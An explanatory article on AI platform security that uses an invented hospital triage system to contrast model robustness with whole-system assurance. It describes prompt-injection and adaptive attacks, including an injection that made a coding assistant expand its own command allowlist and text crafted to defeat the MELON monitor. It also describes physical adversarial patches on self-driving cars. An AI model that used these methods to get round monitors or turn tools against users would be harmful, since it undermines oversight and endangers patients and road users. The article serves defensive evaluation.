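# Trusted AI platforms: from model robustness to the security of the whole system

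## The learned component and the platform around it

An AI platform is everything needed to build, store, run, connect and maintain a trained model: the supply of data, the software, the hardware, the software's permissions, and the working habits of the staff. The model is a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face recognisers and chatbots each have a learned component surrounded by a good deal of ordinary software.

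Researchers usually test the security of a learned component by feeding it hostile inputs. Model robustness is how well the model keeps giving correct or permitted outputs when an attacker chooses those inputs from a stated set, such as small changes to an image or rewordings of a forbidden request. System-level security is wider and covers whether the whole system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability against a stated attacker. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can access it, integrity means that data and behaviour are not changed without authorisation, and availability means that the service works when its users need it.

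Much of the research has dealt with model robustness. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues drew on their evaluation of a machine-learning product in large-scale use and observed that the vast majority of work on adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err) studies neural networks in isolation. A similar problem arose earlier in computer security. In *Security Engineering*, a widely used textbook, Anderson recalls systems that vendors advertised as secure because the hardware was secure, but that broke badly when someone ran a particular application on them or used the equipment in a way the designers had not foreseen.

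### A hospital that ranks its referral letters

The example here is an invented hospital that receives referral letters from family doctors by email. A program extracts the text, adds a few lines from the patient's record and passes everything to a language model, which assigns the letter an urgency category. The hospital started from an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone may download, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own past letters. The model can also make an appointment through a booking tool, which emails a confirmation to the address given in the letter.

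Most of the invented hospital's system already exists. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes a system called RITA that receives referral letters and predicts an urgency and an action, such as an endoscopy. If a letter meets set criteria, RITA completes the triage in the patient administration system without human interaction, and can then pass the case to a booking team. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI* reports that the clinic has a generative AI system that flags urgent referrals and summarises documents for staff to check. In the invented hospital, the model also makes the booking.

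There is little evidence on how well such models rank letters, which is a separate question from security. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language*, searched for studies up to February 2024 and found ten that compared language processing with human triage. Eight described prototypes, and only one model was in use in a live hospital, where staff used it voluntarily to correct human misclassifications. More recently, Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, gave 23 language models 20 constructed letters, none written to deceive them. The best models matched the consensus of four specialists on 18 letters, but some models still put patients in too low a category. The consensus is itself a somewhat uncertain standard, because the four specialists, ranking independently,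 had all chosen the same category in only half the cases.

The hospital's platform has these parts:

- the mailbox and the program that extracts text from letters;
- the archive of past letters that supplied the training data;
- the model file, and the server and processors that run it;
- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that accompany every letter;
- the link to patient records;
- the booking tool, with the credentials that let it into the appointment system;
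- the logs and alarms;
- the clinicians, clerks and engineers.

Its assets, the things worth attacking, include the records and letters, the weights (which may retain fragments of the letters used in training), the order of the queue, the credentials, the limited supply of appointments and the list of bookings. Anderson points out that an observer who sees only that someone exchanges encrypted messages with a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases can infer the treatment. A booking list that links names to clinics reveals at least as much.

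The hospital wants to prevent three harms. An urgent case could wait too long; Roberts notes that in early inflammatory arthritis, delay is associated with worse long-term joint outcomes. A patient's record could leak to an outsider. The tool could also make a false booking, which takes a slot from a real patient.

### From the first letter to the next model

To collect training data, hospital staff export old letters and label each with the urgency category a clinician chose. Training adjusts the weights of the downloaded model until its rankings match those labels reasonably well. The result is a large file, which is stored until deployment. Before deployment, an engineer usually converts the file to the format the serving software expects, and often rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The serving software loads the converted file into memory,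 takes in letters and returns categories, while connectors supply patient records and carry booking requests to the appointment system. Monitoring collects logs and raises alarms. Eventually the hospital replaces the model with one that uses a newer base or has been fine-tuned again.

An attacker has something to gain at every stage, and it is rarely the same thing twice.

| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
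|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Copy the archived letters | Add or relabel letters so that the model learns a wrong ranking | Delete or spoil the archive |
| Training | Read letters off the training machines | Plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose | Halt the run or use up its computing budget |
| Storage | Copy the weights | Swap the model file for another | Delete the file, or encrypt it for ransom |
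| Conversion | Copy the weights on their way through | Alter the weights or slip program code into the new file | Produce a file that will not load |
| Serving | Obtain other patients' letters from the server | Send a letter that the model misranks | Send letters that take very long to process |
| Data and tools | Have a record sent to an outside address | Make false bookings | Fill every free slot |
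| Monitoring | Read logs that contain letters | Erase the traces of an attack | Bury staff in false alarms |
| Replacement | Recover old weights from a discarded disk | Install a false update, or bring back an old, weak version | Block an urgent fix |

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, presents a similar map with a training environment and an operation environment, and sorts the known attacks on AI systems into eleven types. Data from operation can flow back into training, so a letter from an outsider may shape the model that the hospital deploys months later. The guide singles out one impact, compromise of the surrounding system, because it can enable many other attacks and harm all three properties at once.

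The guide assumes that the operator already has ordinary protection against intruders, so it leaves out conventional break-ins, such as the theft of a model through unauthorised access. That is a fair limit for a guide to attacks specific to AI. But the hospital can't make the same assumption, because someone with a stolen password to the storage server can swap the model file without knowing anything about machine learning.

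### Trusted parts and trustworthy parts

Security engineers use "trusted" in a sense that often misleads newcomers. Anderson uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee is seen selling secret key material to a foreign diplomat. If nobody authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy. Nobody can observe that a component will never fail, so in practice "trustworthy" means that evidence has shown the component to deserve the reliance placed on it.

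The security policy in that definition is a short statement of how a system protects what matters. Anderson's example is a bank's rule that two managers must authorise every transaction over a million dollars. The hospital might require that no record leave the hospital except to the patient or the referring doctor, that every booking correspond to a genuine referral, and that a clinician see every possibly urgent letter within a day.

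The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. In a conventional computer, it includes the core of the operating system and usually a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every security-relevant request against the policy and that nobody can bypass or alter. Engineers try to keep the base small because the failure of any part breaks the policy. The requirement that nobody can alter the monitor is easy to violate. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Amp, a coding assistant that could edit its own settings file. An attacker used prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a language model processes, to make the assistant add malicious commands to the list of those it could run automatically. The check still ran, but it now allowed the attacker's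 commands.

Whether a component belongs to the trusted computing base depends on how it connects to the rest of the system. If the hospital's booking tool carries out any request the model produces, the rule about genuine referrals holds only as long as the model never requests a false booking. Because its failure can break the policy, the model is part of the trusted computing base, even if no one decided to put it there. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast operating systems and hardware, which behave predictably, with language models, which can return different outputs for the same prompt and which nobody can prove will always enforce a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the policy outside it.

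No part of the system is secure against everybody, so a claim about security needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In one threat model for the hospital, an outsider can send email to the referral address, knows which open-weight model the hospital started from, and wants a patient's record. In another, a patient wants to jump the queue and adds a few misleading sentences to his own letter, which would delay someone else's care. In a third, the attacker is a dishonest supplier of model files, and defences against the first two attackers may not work against the supplier.

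Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify a claim about how a system will behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want good reasons to believe that a system will never show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only at a very low, quantified rate, such as once in a million demands. Anderson defines assurance as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way, based on evidence that can include how and by whom the system was developed, failure statistics, bug reports, and even insurance claims. Both definitions concern a system and a kind of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks, and that critical systems need an assurance case, a documented argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

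### The assurance gap

Suppose the hospital's supplier reports that the model resisted 98 per cent of hostile letters in a test. The assurance gap is the difference between what such a result supports and what the hospital must show about its system. It has four sources.

A robustness test sends hostile inputs to a finished model, so it doesn't measure resistance to the many attacks that start elsewhere. Of the eleven types that Kiribuchi and colleagues list, data poisoning requires a way to insert training data, model poisoning requires a way to tamper with the training program or the model, and code injection requires only that the victim load a malicious model file. Adversarial fine-tuning removes safeguards through further training. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker disturbs physical memory until stored bits flip, which makes the model malfunction even though its file is unchanged.

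The share of attacks that fool the model can overstate the danger, because a model's error does not always lead to harm. In the dependability engineering terms that Bloomfield and Rushby set out, a fault is the cause of trouble, an error is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a failure is the system's departure from specified or expected behaviour. A misleading sentence in a letter may produce an error if the model wrongly labels the letter "routine" in the queue. If a nurse skims the queue and moves the letter up, no failure follows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise does not count a prohibited action as a violation when a mechanism blocks it before it executes.

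Testing components separately can also understate the system's risk. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that complex systems often fail because components that each meet their requirements interact in unanticipated ways. They add that the cause is often a system boundary drawn too narrowly, around the mechanism and its immediate users. At the hospital, the model might correctly rank a letter as urgent and the booking tool correctly refuse the request because no early slot is free. If nobody has arranged for refused requests to reach a person, the patient waits even though every component has passed its test.

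*Differences between the tested and the running system.* An assessment covers only the components the assessors examined. Christodorescu and colleagues tie it to a specific version of the trusted computing base, specific request types and the policy written for them, and they ask for a new assessment when the base or its boundary changes. The hospital's supplier may have tested full-precision weights with its own prompt, while the hospital runs rounded weights with a different prompt, on serving software that an engineer updated last week.

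Roberts's results give some idea of how much a prompt can matter. Under a short prompt, larger models ranked the letters more accurately. With the same models and letters, a longer prompt that included explicit expectations and worked examples cut the variance in accuracy between models from 0.014 to 0.003, and larger models were no longer more accurate. Roberts measured accuracy, and robustness to attack may be more or less sensitive to the prompt, but a supplier's score still applies to only one combination of model and prompt.

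*Attackers who adapt.* A fixed test set covers the attacks its makers thought of, but a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a probabilistic monitor that denies unauthorised requests 99 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. The real chance is probably higher, since the attacker can learn from each refusal. The hospital's open-weight base model adds to the risk, because an outsider can download it and practise attacks without leaving refused letters in the hospital's logs.

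*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that defences built to spot instructions hidden in data have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. It conjectures, but does not prove, that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. However, it acknowledges that model-level defences can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks.

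## What a robustness test of a model measures

In a robustness test, testers start with inputs whose correct answers are known, such as letters that clinicians have already ranked, and look for changes that make the model answer incorrectly. The score depends on which changes they allow, how hard they search, and how much they know about the model.

### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the probability that a model is right on an input of the kind it will meet in use. Robust accuracy is the probability that it is right on the input and on every permitted alteration of it. Write x for an input, y for its right answer, f for the model and S(x) for the permitted set, which contains x itself and all the alterations the testers allow. Then

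robust accuracy = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) ].

An input counts as a failure if the model gets even one of millions of permitted alterations wrong. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and permitting additional alterations can't raise it.

For images, researchers often limit how much the pixel values may change, because a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person. Letters have no such natural limit. The hospital's testers might allow spelling mistakes, rewordings that keep the clinical facts, or three extra sentences, and the same model would have a different robust accuracy under each rule. They also have to exclude alterations that change the right answer. If an added sentence truthfully reports crushing chest pain, the letter has become urgent, and the model is right to move it up the queue.

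Nobody can try every alteration in a large set, so the search ends when the attack budget runs out. The budget may be measured in queries to the model, computing time or hours of human work.

Testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three settings, one white-box and two black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, and sees the model's numerical scores for its possible outputs in one setting and only the final answer in the other. An outsider attacking the hospital falls between white-box and black-box, with full access to the base model the hospital downloaded but none to the weights it fine-tuned. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence,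 as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. They also assume ample computing power, and would not consider a defence computationally secure if a cluster of processors could break it in 24 hours.

Cryptographers state such assumptions compactly by defining security as a game against an adversary with listed capabilities. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models, where the capabilities are seeing the model, inserting material while it learns, and inserting material when it answers. In cryptography, a system is secure if every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage in the game. Robustness testers try only a handful of particular adversaries, which usually cannot tamper with training.

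### Failed attacks and certificates

Suppose the model ranks 90 of 100 test letters correctly as written, and the testers find permitted alterations that make it rank 30 of those 90 incorrectly. The measured robust accuracy is 60 per cent. The true figure for these letters may be lower, since a longer search might have found alterations that work on more of them. A search for attacks therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

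A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration in the permitted set changes the model's answer on a given input, so the share of inputs with certified correct answers is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If certificates for the same permitted set cover 45 of the correctly ranked letters, the true robust accuracy lies between 45 and 60 per cent, and 15 letters remain undecided.

Randomized smoothing is a method that can certify even large image classifiers, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Suppose some referrals reach the hospital as scans, and an image classifier sorts each page into letters, forms and test results. The smoothing program makes many copies of the page, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that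 a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the page shorter than R can then alter the returned class, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

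The formula works because when an attacker moves the page by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, and the old and new clouds largely overlap as long as d is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). R is the distance at which these two probabilities are equal.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. At a distance of 0.3 the top class still has a probability of at least 75 per cent, and at 0.64 both worst-case probabilities reach one half.

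That is a small distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes only one value can move it by just under 0.64 without effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the same distance evenly over them can change each by about 0.0017, less than half a step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Rotating a page or putting a sticky note across one corner typically changes the pixel values by a much greater distance, so the guarantee does not cover it.

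The certificate applies to the whole procedure of adding noise and voting, not to the original classifier on its own. Engineers estimate pA and pB from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only at a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. A larger σ would widen the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but heavier noise makes the votes less decisive and lowers accuracy.

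A typed letter has no pixels to blur, but researchers can define a set of permitted changes to its text, such as a list of allowed synonyms for each word. An attacker who uses prompt injection, however, writes whole paragraphs, and the resulting letter is not a small variation on an honest one. The figures for language models below are all empirical.

### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

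For language models, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something the model's designer meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to turn the system against its user. Injection is the greater risk for the hospital because strangers write the letters and its own staff are the users.

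A robustness test needs a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. With a tool-using agent, a program can often check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. Jailbreaks are harder to score, and testers often use another language model as the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can themselves be attacked. Automated scoring can also mislead in simpler ways. In one of their experiments, the attacking program raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which had no bearing on how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

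The 99 per cent monitor that Christodorescu and colleagues imagine is one case of a general rule. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after ten attempts and about 63 per cent after a hundred. An attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost.

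Published results often depart from this curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single "very strong" attack on Opus 4.5, an older model from the developer Anthropic, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

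The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 2 per cent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but after a hundred attempts at each scenario the attacker has broken only about 43 per cent of them, because more attempts don't help in the other half. Repeating nearly the same attempt also helps less than trying a new one, since a model that ignored a letter the first time will probably ignore a copy of it. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts. A test report should therefore give the measured rate at several values of k and the share of scenarios the attacker broke at least once.

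### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a study in which they attacked 12 defences, using methods fitted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

The defences work in four ways. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

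All the attacks repeat a loop of proposing hostile text, scoring the result, selecting the best candidates, and updating the method for the next round. The researchers ran this loop in four forms. A gradient attack uses the model's internals to calculate promising word changes. A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks, with 32 sessions of five tries for each sample. A search attack has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

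Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office and travel tasks with simulated tools. The table gives success rates from Nasr and colleagues for two of the four models they tested, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack text and then with the search attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
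|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the first row, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every fixed attack, but the search attack succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios, taking a median of 58 queries when it did. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results might think the model needed no protection.

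The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack had a success rate of 98 per cent against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ. To defeat Data Sentinel, the attacker had to evade the detector and make the model do a different task. The model performed that task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

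Tests of MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's task in the second run with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as the result of an injected instruction. The search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time with the model Llama 3.3 70B when it had no knowledge of this scheme. Given a description of the scheme, the attacking program soon produced text that told any system doing a summary to ignore the malicious instructions. The second run then did not repeat the malicious tool call, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

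Human attackers did even better as a group. In 29 scenarios that both faced, the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent, while the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario while the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 had a 75 per cent success rate.

Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of the competition's submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8 per cent with PromptGuard in place. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model weaker. Participants varied widely in skill and could resubmit as often as they liked, so the success rate per submission depends on who took part and how they played as well as on the strength of the defence.

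The study has limits. Its AgentDojo results rest on 80 samples, its models date from 2025 or earlier, and its search attack received the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker may not see. It also excluded systems that fix their sequence of tool calls before reading any untrusted text, because injected text could not change that sequence in most of its scenarios. The researchers still see some practical value in detectors, which stop unsophisticated attacks. But they argue convincingly that while a test can show that a defence is broken, failing to break it doesn't prove it robust.

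The result of a robustness test depends on the attacker used. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two attack-writing models trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found no successful injection against the most advanced language models. Such training rewards the attacker for its successes, so an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A test using only these two attackers would have recorded a success rate of zero, yet the same paper notes that OpenAI's internal attacker, GPT-Red, reportedly succeeded against models of this class.

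### Prompt-injection figures from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition that produced a large public set of attempted attacks. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent, including at least once against every model. Gray Swan has continued the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. Developers compare models using a benchmark that Gray Swan builds from the collected attacks.

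Anthropic published recent results on that benchmark, along with tests of other kinds, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. All the figures in the table come from tests without Anthropic's probes, an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material for injected instructions. The Claude figures in the last three rows are for models run with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

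| Test | Attack effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 41 scenarios | 272,000 human attempts over 13 models | Per attempt: Claude Opus 4.5 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July card, 28 scenarios | 15 attempts from 1,130 fixed attacks | Opus 5 2.0%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September card, 37 scenarios | 15 attempts from 1,804 fixed attacks | Fable 5.1 1.0%, Opus 5 4.8%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% |
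| Coding with the Shade attacker, September card, 40 scenarios | 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios broken; Opus 5 2.68%, 27 broken |
| Computer use with the Shade attacker, July card, 14 scenarios | 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 5 0.54% of attempts, 1 broken; Opus 4.8 7.14%, 7 broken |
| Web browsing, July card, 129 scenarios | 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 5 3.70% of attempts, 11 broken; Opus 4.8 31.5%, 81 broken |

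The attack success rate for a single model varies greatly with the test. For Opus 4.5, it was 0.5 per cent per attempt in the public competition and 4.7 per cent in the benchmark that The Decoder describes, which used attacks chosen for their strength. In the coding part of Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 fixed attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, but Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios, broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios.

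Much of that gap comes from a safeguard unrelated to prompt injection. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a request on a risky subject such as hacking, it hands the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1, and 9.77 per cent of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but a sample that small can't rule out a success rate of nearly 1 per cent. The result reported for Fable 5.1 therefore measured Opus 4.8 almost entirely. The combined figure is still the relevant one for a customer who uses the product. With Anthropic's probes switched on, that figure fell to 2.05 per cent of attempts, though the attacker still succeeded in 18 scenarios.

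Results for Opus 5 also changed between the two cards. Its rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent when Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the hand-over to older models became a factor. In the Shade coding test, the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. The September card also corrects an error in earlier cards: Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" although the models had reasoned before acting. These changes don't suggest that Opus 5 became weaker, but they do mean that a buyer shouldn't compare one model's July figure with another's September figure.

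Test results also depend on the setting. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical screen, and never in the scenarios with ordinary tool calls. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. With a graphical interface and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. The risk from the hospital's booking tool may therefore depend on whether the model calls it directly or clicks through the appointment screens.

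Comparisons between developers require even more caution. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards and rival models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Anthropic leaves out models that competition participants had attacked directly, because the collected attacks fit those models too well. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means every score on the benchmark measures resistance to attacks written for a different model. The coding test has a milder form of the same weakness, because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic thinks Shade has advantages that a real attacker lacks, since a real attacker doesn't know the deployment and risks detection with each attempt. The September card also introduces a version of Shade with longer training and more varied attacks, and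 Anthropic describes its success rates as high.

VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by spring 2026. Only Anthropic showed how attackers' success grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, Meta relied on the AgentDojo benchmark, and Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

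### The claim that a score supports

In the benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts from a fixed stock of 1,804 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 1 per cent of the time across 37 scenarios. The hand-over to older models was active and the injection probes were off. The Shade result shows that we can infer little from this rate about an attacker who prepares for the scenario in advance.

The hospital should ask its supplier to restate the 98 per cent in the same way. A useful answer might read: "Version 3.2, with full-precision weights and our standard prompt, kept the correct urgency category for 98 per cent of 500 letters. Our testers could add up to three sentences to each letter, saw only the model's answers, and had 50 tries per letter." The hospital could then see that the test covered neither the rounded weights it runs nor an attacker who practises on the open-weight base model.

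## When a model's error becomes a failure of the system

Whether a model's wrong answer causes harm depends on the programs and people that act on it. Some of the clearest measurements come from self-driving cars, where researchers can count how often a misled model makes the car drive incorrectly, and from an email service that uses a model to route attachments.

### Stop signs and braking distance

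In a typical driving system, a camera feeds an object detector, a neural network that marks the signs, cars and people in each video frame. A tracker links the detections across frames, so that the system doesn't lose a sign when the detector misses it in one frame. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes. Most published attacks on stop signs target only the detector. The attacker sticks a printed pattern on the sign and counts the frames in which the detector misses it.

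Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often physical attacks on stop signs make a car run the sign. They printed stop signs altered by three published attacks, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and ran four detectors on the video. They fed the measured miss rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controller, and made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car stopped at the line in every run, even though the strongest attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2 per cent of the time and the average over five pairings of attack and detector was about 45 per cent.

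The attacks failed because they hid the sign at the wrong distances. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign 53.1 per cent of the time overall, but the detector still found it in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2 per cent is even less informative. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the attack scored about 100 per cent because the detector couldn't detect even an unaltered stop sign at those distances.

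Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks, RP2 and FTE, to take the whole car into account. They optimised the pattern only for distances at which the detector can see the sign and the car can still stop. They also gave more weight to small images of the sign, because an approaching car records most of its frames from far away. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks on three detectors from the YOLO family.

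| Attack and detector | Original: sign hidden | Original: runs past the stop line | Redesigned: sign hidden | Redesigned: runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 0% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

An attack that causes more detector errors is not always more dangerous. At 25 mph, the original RP2 attack hid the sign 71.2 per cent of the time and caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v3 hid it 70.4 per cent of the time and caused violations in 40 per cent of runs.

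The car's protection also depended on settings outside the model. The researchers repeated the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with a tracker that drops a sign after five missed frames. The car always stopped in time when it braked at 6 metres per second squared, but it ran the sign in half the runs when it braked at 3.4, because gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to about 36. An engineer who softened the braking for passengers' comfort would therefore weaken the protection without changing the model.

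The same approach gave pedestrians much less protection. An existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, without any redesign of the attack.

### Corrections from the rest of the car

A tracker is one of several parts that can cancel a model's error. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA driving simulator to attack three complete driving programs from a public competition. Their attacker knows the weights of the program's image model but nothing about the rest of the program, and places a fixed printed patch on a road, sign or building. Some patches made the model predict a wrong turn that the car did not take. Two of the programs compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two differ too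 much.

Patches meant to stop the car, by contrast, often worked on several programs. This is likely because the GPS rule corrects only the direction of travel, and a car stopped on its route is still pointing the right way. Each safeguard covers particular errors, so an attacker can choose a goal that none of them covers.

An attacker can also respond to the corrections. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim's car, displays a pattern to its camera, and changes the pattern as the victim moves. Both cars obey the traffic rules. The paper reports that in simulation this attack took the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. The driving programs and goals differ too much for a direct comparison with Wong's fixed patches, but the result makes it hard to rely on corrections tested only against fixed attacks.

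*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in a closed loop, where the car's own movements change what its camera sees next. It also cites an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which a patch on the road surface made a car leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, so even an attentive driver might not have prevented it.

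### Commercial cars that remember signs

Some of the researchers behind the stop-sign simulations later tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent models from popular brands past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed each attack against a public detector and hoped it would transfer to the cars. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

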